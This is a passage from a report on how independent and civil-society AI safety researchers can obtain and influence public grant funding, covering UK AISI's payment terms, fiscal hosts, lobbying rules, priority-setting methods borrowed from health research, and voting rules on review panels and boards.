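| 2 | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| 3 | £30,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| 12 | £120,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| 13 | £120,000 | £110,000 | £10,000 |

The researcher needs about £20,000 of working capital from the second month and does not get all of it back until a month after the project ends. Borrowing the money at 10% a year would cost about £1,500 in interest, which AISI does not list as an eligible cost.

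DSIT's deadlines allow a longer wait. If the researcher claims in the middle of the following month and DSIT approves at once but takes the full 30 days to pay, the gap reaches about £25,000. If approval takes two weeks, the gap reaches £30,000.

AISI's Challenge Fund originally had a harsher rule. AISI planned to pay at the end of a project, after approving the final report, though it might agree to part payments. Without part payments, the hypothetical project would have needed the full £120,000 in working capital. Three months after the launch, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears because of feedback from potential applicants, and said this should help smaller organisations in particular. With this change, the hypothetical project would have needed about £100,000 less working capital. AISI also shortened the planned wait for a first-stage decision from 12 weeks to between two and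 four.

Payment in arrears protects a funder from paying for work that never happens, since spent money is hard to recover. A limited advance would keep most of that protection. If the fund paid the hypothetical project £20,000 at the start and deducted it from the last two claims, the researcher would need no working capital. The fund could lose at most the advance, a sixth of the grant. AISI allows an advance only in exceptional cases, but small organisations commonly lack reserves.

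Larger public funders routinely pay in advance. American federal rules make advance payment the default for recipients with adequate financial controls, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) normally lets grantees draw money as they need it. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, pays part of a grant at the start. It holds back a small percentage for a shared insurance fund that covers losses when a recipient cannot repay.

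### Standard terms and the ban on lobbying

AISI does not negotiate DSIT's agreement. This saves lawyers' time and treats recipients equally, but the same clause can be much riskier for a small charity than for a university. If DSIT asks for repayment, the recipient must secure it, even for money it has already passed to others. The agreement also cuts the notice for ending a grant when nobody has broken its terms ("termination for convenience") from three months to 30 working days. A university can usually move staff to another project in six weeks, but a charity with one grant may have to lay them off.

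DSIT made that cut by amending its general conditions, so it can evidently adapt them for a particular scheme. A second standard agreement for small recipients could restore the three months' notice without individual negotiation. ARIA's letter for individuals goes further by including a space for agreed amendments.

The Alignment Project does not pay for lobbying, whether by an outside firm or by the recipient's own staff. The rule stops a government from paying people to lobby it. It hardly affects a mathematician who works alone, but a campaign group would have more difficulty, because the same employee may write a technical report and then brief a member of parliament about it.

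The rule restricts only what the grant pays for. AISI accepts co-funding if the applicant declares it, so a campaign group can pay for lobbying from donations and keep time records to separate it from grant-funded research. The group still needs to know which activities count as lobbying. ARIA's definition covers attempts to influence "legislative or regulatory action", which a cautious finance officer could take to include answering a government consultation. A fund could avoid this doubt with a short list of permitted activities, such as publishing findings, answering consultations and giving evidence to parliamentary committees when invited.

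### What other funders require

UKRI's eligibility rules vary from call to call. Its *Ayrton FAQs* (2024), for a clean-energy programme, allow applications from universities, research institutes with long-term national funding, and independent research organisations that already have the staff to carry out and lead research. "Independent" here describes an organisation, so a person working alone does not qualify. The rules are less strict for UKRI's fellowships on how AI affects science. Applicants do not have to work for their host organisation when they apply, but UKRI expects them to have discussed the plan with it (UKRI, 2025). Researchers can therefore wait for a decision before changing jobs, and will have an employer by the time UKRI pays out the money.

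Some public grants cover only part of a project's cost. Responsible AI UK, a UKRI-funded programme, pays 80% of the full economic cost, which includes a share of overheads. Its *Collaboration Terms and Conditions* (2025) require the recipient to set aside the other 20% before the work starts. For a project with a full cost of £120,000, the recipient must find £24,000 that it won't get back. A university can draw on other income for this, but most independent researchers have none. The Alignment Project, by contrast, covers all eligible costs.

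Payment can also be slower than AISI's. UKRI's *Supplementary HE Guarantee Cost Eligibility Guidance* (2025), which covers British grants that replace Horizon Europe funding, refers to payment quarterly in arrears. If the hypothetical project claimed quarterly, with the same one-month delay, it would need £40,000 of working capital.

NSF normally gives research grants to organisations, although some of its fellowships go to individuals. Individuals can legally take part in Horizon Europe, but most of its collaborative projects require at least three independent participants from three countries. A lone researcher would therefore have to find partners and share the administration with them.

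The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that funds science and technology, accepts applications directly from individuals. Its *Secure AI Grant* programme has offered grants from $10,000 to more than $300,000. The programme asks for brief progress updates and may pay larger grants in instalments that depend on progress. Recipients handle their own taxes. Most of the listed grantees have an affiliation, but one is listed as "Independent".

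The Foresight Institute's newer call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (deadline 31 October 2026), strongly favours people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. It considers applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. Typical grants run from $30,000 to $100,000, less than the hypothetical project's cost of about $160,000. Someone who lives elsewhere and cannot travel might find a British charity willing to act as host more easily than a place in a hub.

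| Funder | Can someone without an employer hold the grant? | When does the money arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | Not as lead applicant, though AISI may find a host | Monthly in arrears; one advance in exceptional cases |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | No; researchers must be based at a university or non-profit | Monthly in arrears; one advance in exceptional cases |
| UKRI | Usually not, but Innovate UK pays for sole traders' labour | Varies; quarterly in arrears on some grants |
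| NSF | Rarely, apart from fellowships | As the recipient needs it |
| Horizon Europe | Yes, but usually with partners | Partly in advance |
| ARIA, individual grants | Yes | On claims for eligible spending |
| Foresight Institute | Yes | May be in instalments |

Foresight spends donations, so it does not have to account to a parliament for each grant. That explains only part of the difference, because ARIA and Innovate UK spend taxpayers' money and have found ways to pay people without employers.

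### Finding a host and agreeing terms

The search for a host should start before the call opens. The Alignment Project gave successful applicants one or two weeks to sign the agreement (AISI's documents differ) and expected work to begin about two weeks later. Few charities could approve a new employee and a government contract that quickly.

A researcher who needs a host can first ask the fund, since AISI has offered to pair people with hosts and should know which organisations have agreed. Award lists can also identify candidates, because a non-profit that has won a public grant has already passed the financial checks. A co-author's university may offer a part-time, fixed-term contract. Otherwise a researcher can approach a fiscal sponsor. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative does similar work, and received Open Philanthropy money on behalf of a university laboratory. AISI accepts foreign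 hosts, but it pays in sterling and fixes the budget at the exchange rate on the day of application, so an overseas host would bear any loss if the pound fell.

Fiscal sponsors usually either take the project in-house and employ the researcher, or keep the project separate and pass the money on as a grant. The Alignment Project's employment rule requires a lead applicant to use the in-house arrangement. Some public funding cannot be passed on as grants at all. For example, *HE guarantee LF guidance*, on Imperial College London's website, excludes "financial support to third parties" from the British guarantee for Horizon Europe projects.

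An 8% fee on the hypothetical £120,000 grant costs £9,600 and leaves £110,400 for research. To keep the full £120,000, the researcher would need to request about £130,400. The Alignment Project covers administrative support, such as finance, legal and personnel services, if it directly supports the project. A sponsor's fee might qualify, but the researcher should get AISI's answer in writing before submitting a budget. The Foresight Institute's Secure AI Grant limits overheads to 10% of direct research costs, so a sponsor's fee could be at most about 9.1% of the whole grant. An 8% fee would fit because it equals 8.7% of the remaining research budget.

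The agreement must also specify who covers costs until the grant is paid. Some sponsors release money only after they receive it, which doesn't work under DSIT's terms because the recipient must pay for the work before claiming. The sponsor therefore has to advance about £20,000 from its own reserves or borrow it, possibly from the researcher. In that case, the researcher's £9,600 payment secures eligibility, but the researcher still has to finance the work.

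Intellectual property needs its own clause. AISI lets the "recipient", which is the host, own what the project produces. British law also normally gives employers the copyright in work that employees do for their jobs. A researcher who wants to keep using the code and data should ask the host to transfer the rights or grant a permanent licence, subject to the broad licence that AISI takes. The host should also promise not to delay publication or edit the findings except where the funder or the law requires it, and should set a time limit for any review.

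If a lead applicant moves to another university, AISI ends the funding agreement, and it would presumably do the same when a researcher leaves a charity. A researcher who falls out with a host could therefore lose the grant. The host can agree in advance to give notice, hand over the data and equipment, and support a request for a new grant agreement elsewhere, but AISI does not have to agree to one. The European Research Council, part of Horizon Europe, lets grant-holders take their grants to a new host.

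Even a good agreement with a host leaves the researcher with less control. The host signs the contract, holds the bank account and answers for every payment. AISI expects it to bear the risks of any collaborators it chooses, and DSIT can ask it to repay money it has already passed on to someone else. A sensible host will therefore want a veto over spending, and as the employer it can dismiss the researcher. It may also refuse work that could embarrass its trustees or other donors. For someone who became independent to criticise governments or AI companies, this loss of control could matter more than the host's fee.

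### Rule changes to request

The Challenge Fund's switch to monthly payments is a useful precedent because AISI made it while the scheme was open, after complaints from people who had not yet received a grant. A request to change a rule is more likely to succeed if it proposes a clause that officials could adopt and explains how the fund would still protect its money.

A host provided by the fund is probably the easiest change to win, since AISI has already offered something close to it. It would also be cheap. If five independent researchers each received £120,000, an 8% fee would cost the fund £48,000 in total, less than 0.2% of the Alignment Project's £27m. Direct grants to individuals would take more work because DSIT would need a new agreement, though it could start from ARIA's. The following clauses could go into a response to a draft call:

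> An applicant without a host may submit an expression of interest, and the fund will check eligibility before it signs an agreement. The fund will name at least one host organisation when the call opens, publish its terms, and pay its fee in addition to the research budget. A recipient without enough reserves may receive two months' budgeted costs when it signs, which the fund will deduct from the final claims. An individual may hold a grant of up to £120,000, subject to identity checks and an annual accountant's certificate, and may charge their own labour at a published rate. A researcher may move the grant to another eligible host with the fund's consent, which it will not unreasonably refuse. The ban on lobbying does not cover publishing research, answering public consultations or giving evidence at the invitation of a parliamentary committee.

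## Influencing research priorities before a call opens

A fund cannot pay for work on a topic that its call leaves out, even if it has fair reviewers and better eligibility rules. The best time to ask for a wider scope is before the call opens, because afterwards staff would have to change the terms of a competition that people have already entered.

### What AISI's agenda lets in

The Alignment Project judged every first-stage application against its published research priorities. Applications had to pass on both relevance and quality, so an excellent proposal outside those priorities would fail.

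UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the fund's two broad questions into narrower ones for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It covers some disciplines in far more detail than others. AISI asks applicants not to read this as a ranking, and explains that much of the difference reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far. For example, AISI said on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, that many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

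AISI is open to unlisted topics, but applicants whose subject has a detailed entry can build a proposal around its subproblems, while others have to argue for their topic's relevance within the form's word limit. The uneven detail probably helps some applicants unintentionally. An experiment on whether people who judge AI debates can be misled would fit the agenda easily, but a study of emotional dependence on chatbots probably would not, since the agenda is about AI systems that take dangerous actions.

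Researchers who study people may lose most when funders describe their calls in technical terms. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They argue that such descriptions discourage human-centred proposals "before they are written". They also write that past grants went mainly to technical safety work, but they did not measure this and cite only two examples, the Alignment Project and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders begin to include research on how AI and society affect each other.

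The survey gives better evidence of how an agenda can become narrow. In every discipline, researchers valued studies with human participants more than their current practice reflected. For a serious risk that already exists, researchers who study AI's social effects rated human studies 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. Subtracting both leaves technical researchers with almost no preference for human studies (0.09 points) for serious future risks such as human extinction. Technical staff who write an agenda about such risks may therefore leave out most human studies without meaning to exclude anyone.

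Budget limits can have the same effect. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had planned a neuroscience experiment on how people work with AI, estimated to cost $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. AISI's Challenge Fund capped its grants at £200,000 (about $267,000), so it could not have paid for the whole experiment even if the topic had been in scope. Anyone who asks a fund to add a topic should also ask for a budget and duration that make the work possible.

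### Chances to comment

Researchers' earliest opportunity is informal contact with programme staff, which is most useful while the staff are still drafting the call. AISI admits that its agenda follows its collaborators' work, which suggests that such contact matters. One of the Alignment Project's expert advisers is Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. AI control is one of the fund's main subjects, and AISI refers applicants to Redwood's list of open problems alongside those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Redwood persuaded AISI to fund this work or whether AISI was already interested and approached Redwood.

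A researcher with fewer connections could publish a similar list on a neglected topic and send it to staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which may already be choosing priorities for its next grant programmes. AISI has said it wants to cover the thinner parts of the agenda in the same detail, so an entry that already sets out the problem, subproblems and recent work would save its staff time.

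Governments also publish requests for information, which invite anyone to comment in writing before officials settle a policy. In February 2025 the White House requested comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) reports that the White House received more than 8,700. The plan, published that July, recommended federal investment in research on AI interpretability and control. Many safety researchers wanted this, but it is hard to tell whether their comments, among thousands of others, made any difference.

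*One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes a better-documented attempt, which failed. When the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) invited comments on new rules for managing the risks of government AI, advocacy groups urged it to apply the rules to federal grants as well. The final memo, issued in 2024, exempted grants, and so did the memo that replaced it in 2025.

Those groups wanted one rule for the whole government. Without it, they would have to persuade agencies one call at a time. American agencies set out their priorities and conditions in notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs). Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 of these notices from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it. Only nine grant programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Agencies can rarely add conditions once funding has begun, so a group that wants mandatory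 safety tests, for example, has to ask for them before the notice appears.

Some funders consult on a work programme, a multi-year plan from which they later draw individual calls. Horizon Europe plans its calls this way. A comment at this stage could influence several calls, though it may take years to affect a grant. Canada similarly asked for comments on the renewal of its national AI strategy in 2025 and appointed a task force. Faveri and colleagues finished their report that November, too early to compare the comments with a new strategy. Respondents to any such consultation can ask the funder to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell which comments had an effect.

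Funders take clarification questions after a call has opened. The Alignment Project stopped taking them four weeks before applications closed. In 2024, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme accepted questions until four days before each deadline.

The Alignment Project's answers changed while the call was open. On 30 July 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended that projects last four to six months and described its funding agreement as "not negotiable". On 13 August, two days after a webinar for applicants, it published a second version that recommended six to 24 months, except for projects that AISI funded directly. This version described the agreement as "typically not negotiable". People at the webinar had complained that the timetable left no time to hire researchers, and one had asked what would happen if a project needed ethics approval. Longer projects suit studies with human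 participants, which need time for both hiring and ethics approval.

The complaints may have had an effect, but the AI Security Institute gives no reason for the changes, and its record of updates lists only the added webinar questions. The longer period could also have come from the other backers' rules. The answer on non-technical research stayed the same. These changes, like the Challenge Fund's switch to monthly payments, suggest that applicants can sometimes improve a fund's terms after it opens, but there is no sign that they can change its topics.

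Legislative hearings follow the legislature's timetable, not the fund's, and are more likely to affect a funder's budget or general instructions than the wording of one call. Committees choose the witnesses and often invite companies. The four witnesses at the US Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing on AI competition were executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. Bo and colleagues recommend that parliamentary testimony include a range of disciplines and research methods.

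Pressure from legislators can change later calls even without a hearing. Bateyko and Levy describe a crime-prevention grant from the US housing department that paid for security cameras in public housing. Journalists revealed that some housing officials had used the cameras to watch their own tenants, in some cases with facial recognition. The officials had broken none of the department's rules, but members of Congress demanded that it intervene. The department then banned automated surveillance in future grants. This case concerned a condition on grants rather than a research topic, and researchers who want a new topic will seldom have evidence as persuasive as the specific abuse that the press and Congress could cite.

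### What taking part costs a small organisation

Anyone can answer a consultation for free, but a good answer takes time. Suppose a non-profit with four staff responds to five consultations a year and spends five working days on each. That takes 25 days, or about 11% of one employee's working year, and costs £7,500 at £300 a day. The organisation may never learn whether anyone read its comments. Universities and AI companies often have staff employed to do this work.

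Small groups can reduce the work by writing joint responses or adapting one list of research problems for several funders. They should also spend less time on consultations where the funder has already published a nearly final draft. A short meeting with programme staff may be more useful than a long submission, but such meetings favour people who already know the staff. Funders that want comments from a wider group could pay people for their time, as some health projects pay patients.

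### How the James Lind Alliance sets priorities

Health research has a more formal way to give outsiders a say in priorities. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings together patients, carers and clinicians in "priority setting partnerships", each of which covers one condition or area of care. Each partnership agrees on ten questions that researchers should study. The Alliance's guidebook explains the method (James Lind Alliance, 2021).

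The process begins with a steering group, usually of about 12 people, that represents patients, carers and clinicians. A neutral adviser trained by the Alliance chairs it. The group decides what the partnership will cover and publishes a protocol. Its members declare their interests and usually meet monthly.

The group then runs an open survey that asks patients, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer. An information specialist removes out-of-scope answers and combines similar ones into summary questions. The specialist keeps a record linking each question to the original answers, so that anyone can check whether the rewording changed what people meant.

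The specialist then checks the questions against existing evidence by searching for systematic reviews, which gather and compare all the reliable studies on a question. A question stays on the list if no up-to-date review answers it, or if a review shows that the answer is still uncertain. The partnership publishes how it made these checks.

In a second survey, patients, carers and clinicians vote for the questions they consider most important. Their votes reduce the list to fewer than 30, as Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* explains.

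About 30 people rank the shortlisted questions individually before a final workshop. There they discuss and rank the questions in small groups, and the facilitators combine the results. After a second round of small-group ranking, all the participants agree on the final ten.

In a James Lind Alliance partnership, researchers who are not also patients, carers or clinicians cannot vote, even if they lead it. They may sit on the steering group and help turn the priorities into research questions. The Alliance also bars drug companies from the vote and does not let businesses with an interest in the outcome fund a partnership directly. It reasons that researchers and companies already have other ways to influence what gets studied.

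### Mismatched priorities, and whether funders respond

The Alliance cites evidence that patients and researchers have different research priorities. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe et al., 2015) compared the treatments in these partnerships' priorities with those in registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial trials.

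The gap with commercial trials is unsurprising, since drug companies test drugs. The non-commercial figure is more relevant to public and charitable funders, whose trials still featured drugs about twice as often as the priorities did. Researchers therefore cannot assume they already know what patients and clinicians want. The trials may still have been a good use of money, because a less popular question may be easier to answer or may help more people.

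Much less is known about whether funders adopt the lists. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships, including 13 who had led one. They noted that few earlier studies had examined what happens after the ranking. Interviews like these can show how a list reaches a funder, but not what share of the lists leads to new grants.

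Funders do not have to act on a list of research priorities. Each James Lind Alliance partnership must promote its own priorities, which the Alliance warns can take months or years. It advises partnerships to decide at the start which funders they want to influence. The National Institute for Health Research funds the Alliance's central team but does not normally fund the partnerships themselves. An AI safety group would do well to get a fund's written promise to respond to its list before spending a year producing it.

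### A version for AI safety

An AI safety partnership would first have to decide who takes the place of patients and clinicians. If it studied human oversight of AI in public services, for example, it could recruit people affected by automated decisions, the staff who check those decisions, and people who have investigated AI failures. Unions, consumer groups and disability charities could help find them. Choosing participants is harder for risks that lie mostly in the future, because the people those risks would harm cannot report from experience.

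The Alliance denies most researchers a vote because they already have influence, but independent researchers often have little. A partnership could let them vote if they declared their interests and were only a minority of voters. AI companies, like drug companies, would have no vote and could not pay for the exercise directly. The Alignment Project would therefore need to fund it with money from governments or foundations instead of from OpenAI or Anthropic.

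AI research moves quickly and has few systematic reviews, so the partnership would also have to change the evidence check to include recent preprints and technical reports. The Alliance already allows other kinds of evidence where reviews are unsuitable, as long as the partnership explains its method.

A typical health partnership takes 12 to 18 months. One on a narrow AI topic might take 12 months: two to set up, three for the first survey, three to sort and check the questions, two for the second survey, and two for the workshop and the final list. The cost estimates in the table use the Alliance's figures for staff time and assume that everyone receives £300 a day and that the steering group meets for half a day each month.

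| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chair | 10 days | £3,000 |
| Coordinator | 1.5 days a week for a year | £23,400 |
| Information specialist | 30 days | £9,000 |
| Steering group | 12 people, 12 half-days each | £21,600 |
| Workshop | 30 participants and two extra facilitators, one day | £9,600 |
| Venue, travel and surveys | – | £6,000 |
| Total | | £72,600 |

This total is less than 0.3% of the Alignment Project's £27m, but nearly ten times what the small non-profit above would spend on consultations in a year. The fund could more realistically pay for it than the groups taking part could. The total excludes the project leader's time and the work of promoting the list afterwards.

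AI research can also change a lot in a year, so new models could make some of the questions obsolete before the workshop. The partnership could reduce this risk by choosing broad questions, such as how to tell whether a human supervisor still understands what an AI system is doing, and letting applicants choose which models to study. It could also repeat the second survey every year without restarting the whole process.

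### Would public priorities displace urgent technical work?

Critics could reasonably object that a public vote would take money from urgent work that few people understand. Survey respondents are unlikely to ask for a proof about the limits of debate, even if the safety of future systems depends on one. Campaign groups may also mobilise their supporters to vote for a cause that already gets plenty of attention.

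One reply is that experts can screen the questions without choosing between them. They can remove questions that research has already answered, correct technical mistakes, and explain what a study could realistically find out. Each question is linked to the original survey answers, which makes it harder for experts to insert their own preferences.

Screening can remove weak questions, but it cannot add important ones that nobody thought to ask. The Alliance partly makes up for this by searching the literature for gaps as well as surveying people, and an AI partnership could ask technical researchers to submit questions. Voters might still rank an unfamiliar mathematical problem last, and if the experts then restored it to the list, they would be choosing the priorities themselves.

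Leaving everything to experts is also a problem, because they disagree about what is urgent. UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately focused on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so a poll of that community might have produced a different agenda. This is a reason not to treat any one group of experts as the authority on urgency, but it also shows that a small team can back unpopular ideas that a vote would probably reject.

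The method suits some parts of AI safety better than others. People who work with AI systems know things about human oversight and everyday failures that a technical team may miss, and they can judge which of these problems matter most to them. They can contribute much less to a choice between two approaches in learning theory. A fund could use a jointly agreed list for calls on subjects like human oversight and let specialists set the agenda for subjects like learning theory. It would still need to decide how much money each call gets, which the partnership's vote would not settle.

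## Seats for civil society on review panels and boards

A fund's panels and boards decide how much money each call gets and which applications win. Civil-society researchers can ask to join as reviewers, advisers or voting board members.

| Seat | What the holder can change | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Scores, and so which applications go forward | The criteria, the budget and the final choice |
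| Adviser | Priorities and draft rules, if the staff agree | Everything, if the staff do not agree |
| Voting board member | Awards, and also rules and budgets if the board sets them | Anything the other members have the votes to win |

An adviser's seat is the easiest for a fund to offer because the fund gives up no control. It can still be useful, because an adviser who reads a draft call for proposals can object to a rule about applicants' employment before it excludes anyone. A board member, by contrast, may see only the applications that met the rule.

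A seat's title can be a poor guide to its influence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which assesses the risks of advanced AI and awards no grants, is an example. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert advisory panel, while about 30 civil-society organisations had the lesser role of reviewing a draft. But the writers had full discretion over the text, and one of the two lead writers, Stephen Clare, is credited as "Independent". He probably had more influence on the report than any government's nominee.

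### The Alignment Project's advisers

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project. Five are university academics: Andrea Lincoln (Boston University), Marcelo Mattar (New York University), Shafi Goldwasser (University of California, Berkeley), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) and Zico Kolter (Carnegie Mellon University). Buck Shlegeris runs the non-profit Redwood Research. Sydney Levine is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, though the "TBC" after Levine's name suggests that AISI had not yet confirmed the appointment.

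Civil society therefore has one of the seven advisers, or two if Bengio is counted under his non-profit, LawZero, which has a grant from the fund. All seven are researchers affiliated with institutions, and none represents a campaign group, a union or a consumer body.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the advisers' role as guiding and doesn't mention a vote on grants. The advisers may have some influence after the awards, because AISI includes them among the experts who can support funded teams. A group that wants a say in who gets the money would do better to ask for seats on the assessment panel or the Selection Board Panel. It could point out that each backer may already score applications by its own criteria, so the fund must have a way to handle a second set of scores.

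### Patient advocates who score grants

Most of the experience with outside reviewers comes from health research. The US Defense Department, for example, runs a Breast Cancer Research Program in which trained patient advocates score applications alongside scientists.

The programme exists because the National Breast Cancer Coalition and other groups lobbied for more research money in 1992 and Congress put it in the defence budget, according to *Consumer Involvement*, by the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs (CDMRP), the office that runs this and similar grant schemes. Congress gave the breast cancer programme $145m for the 2026 financial year, out of $1.27bn for 34 programmes (CDMRP, 2026). Campaigners still frequently lobby members of Congress to add such money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding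 for FY2026* (2026). Advocates who help to win a fund's budget have a strong claim to a place on its panels, but independent AI safety researchers who approach an existing fund have less to bargain with.

Applications go through two rounds of review. In the first, a panel scores their scientific merit. The panel has a chair, six to 20 scientists and usually two to four "consumers", CDMRP's word for patients, survivors, relatives and carers. In the second, a programmatic panel of eight to 18 scientists, clinicians and consumers compares applications from different areas and recommends which to fund, along with any changes to the programme's goals. Consumers have full votes in both rounds.

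The advocates on the second panel are experienced. CDMRP's *Breast Cancer Research Program FY 2026 Programmatic Panel* includes Ngina Lythcott of the Black Women's Health Imperative, Tracy Solak of the Young Survival Coalition and Pat Haugen of South Dakota Breast Cancer Advocacy. Haugen's title is "Chair Emeritus", so an advocate has presumably chaired the panel. Advocates also take part in the research itself. According to CDMRP, at least one of the programme's 2026 calls requires every team to include two or more advocates.

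A contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), recruits the consumers for the first round. Under its current *Consumer Reviewer Nomination Form* (2026), candidates must have the disease or be a relative or carer of someone who does, and an advocacy organisation in which they are active must recommend them. They need a high-school diploma but no degree. They submit a CV and a personal statement, which covers questions such as how they would prepare to review unfamiliar biology, and then have a telephone interview. They must also agree to represent the views of everyone affected by the disease, not just their own. GDIT keeps those who pass on a list and asks them each year whether they are available.

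An experienced consumer mentors each new reviewer, and a scientific panel manager helps them understand the applications and write critiques. CDMRP estimates that preparation takes about 40 hours over four to six weeks. The panel then typically meets by video for one or two days. GDIT pays consumers a consultant's fee, which CDMRP calls small, and requires them to sign confidentiality agreements.

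Even with full votes, advocates have little influence if scientists greatly outnumber them. CDMRP's rules allow a panel of 20 scientists and two advocates, and also one of six scientists and four advocates. If every score counts equally and the advocates all rate an application two points higher than the scientists do, they raise the average score by 0.18 points on the first panel and by 0.8 on the second.

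### NGOs on the Global Fund's board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a pooled fund, gives non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and affected communities votes on its governing board. Its bylaws (2016), last amended in May 2022, provide for 20 voting members. Donors hold eight seats, developing countries seven, and the private sector and private foundations one each. Civil society holds the other three: one for an NGO from a developed country, one for an NGO from a developing country, and one for an NGO representative who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The chair, the vice-chair and six others attend without a vote. The Global Fund's *Board* page still lists 20 voting members, divided equally between donors and "implementers", who run the programmes.

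The board has much wider powers than the breast cancer panels. It sets the fund's strategy and the principles for its grants, approves funding proposals, and can replace the executive director. An independent Technical Review Panel scores applications and makes recommendations, but the board appoints the panel's members. An NGO board member can therefore vote on funding proposals and influence who judges them and by what principles.

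Each constituency chooses its own board member, subject to minimum standards that the board may set. Members normally serve two years and can name an alternate. They represent their constituency but must also act in the fund's best interests.

Each NGO board member has a delegation that helps prepare for meetings and reports back afterwards. The director of the Global Fund Advocates Network belongs to the developed-country NGO delegation, and the network publishes a guide to board meetings and meets allies who attend them (GFAN, 2025). The Developing Country NGO Delegation used its *51st GF Board Meeting Key Outcomes* (2024) to tell its constituency what it had argued, including its request for more documented analysis of how countries fared after they stopped receiving Global Fund money. An independent researcher who joined a board alone would have to do this work without help.

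The Global Fund's model has weaknesses too. The chair and vice-chair can take urgent decisions between meetings, and the chair has the final say if they disagree. They must notify the board at once and explain the urgency, but the NGO members may learn of the decision only after it has taken effect. Aidspan's *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (2014) called the NGOs' full voting role "innovative and admired" but judged that the board had consistently performed its routine duties badly.

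### How many votes can block a decision

The Global Fund's board tries to reach consensus, but any voting member can call a vote if that fails. A motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each of two groups. The donor group has the eight donors, the private-sector member and the foundation. The implementer group has the seven developing countries and the three civil-society members. Global Fund bylaws require the same majorities for the final vote on a new executive director, according to a paper for the board's 54th meeting.

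A motion needs support from two-thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of a group are present, that means seven votes, so four members can block a motion by not voting for it. The three civil-society members therefore need one ally among the seven developing countries. In a single body of 20 with the same threshold, a motion would need 14 votes, so blocking it would take seven members, and the same three would need four allies.

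| Voting rule, with everyone present | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Allies that three members need to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of each of two groups of ten | 7 in each group | 4 in either group | 1, from their own group |
| Two-thirds of one body of 20 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Simple majority of one body of 20 | 11 | 10 | 7 |

Attendance can change these numbers because the threshold counts only members who are present. If two of the seven developing countries miss a meeting, a motion needs six of the remaining eight implementers, so the three civil-society members can block it alone. If the only absent member is from civil society, the other two civil-society members need two allies to block a motion.

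The power to block decisions does little to get new ones approved. To pass a proposal of their own, the three members need 11 allies under either two-thirds rule. If the rule applies to each group separately, those allies must be four developing countries and seven members of the donor group. Independent researchers who want a fund to add a topic or drop an employment rule would face the same problem. Their veto would help mainly in bargaining, because they could withhold support for a budget until the other members agreed to discuss the change.

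The Global Fund's board can also approve a motion without a formal vote if too few members object. Four objections from either the donor group or the implementer group are enough to stop most motions, including one to award a grant. But a motion to refuse funding is approved unless four members of each group object, so four implementers can block a grant on their own but need four members of the donor group to join them in blocking a refusal.

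A fund can weaken a minority by changing the voting rule, even if the minority keeps all its seats. The founding document of the Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), which supports work against violent extremism, suggested two voting groups, with two NGO members in the same group as the implementing countries. GCERF's *Governance Documents* (2015) record that its staff proposed starting instead with a simple majority of all members present, "for the sake of simplicity". Anyone negotiating for a seat should also ask about the voting rule.

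### Do outside reviewers change scores or awards?

The breast cancer programme's early evaluation measured attitudes more than decisions. CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels* reports that the programme's staff and contractors surveyed panel members before and after the meetings of 1995, 1996 and 1997. They matched the two questionnaires for 61% to 67% of participants each year. The sample contained 202 consumers and 1,182 scientists. Both groups supported consumer involvement more strongly after working together, and similar proportions of each said that characteristics such as scientific merit had influenced them.

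The evaluators warned that some people had taken part more than once, that the programme had changed over the period, and that people may behave differently when someone is studying them. They did not compare panels with and without advocates. Their results should reassure scientists who expect to dislike working with advocates, but they don't show that advocates changed any awards.

Stronger evidence comes from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of research comparing medical treatments. Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues (2014), in *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*, studied its first round, in November 2012. Scientists alone first scored 480 applications. The top-scoring third went to a second stage, where two new scientists, a patient and another stakeholder, such as a nurse or doctor, scored each one. A 21-person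 panel then discussed the top 98 and scored them again. Only 13 of the final top 25 had been in the scientists' original top 25.

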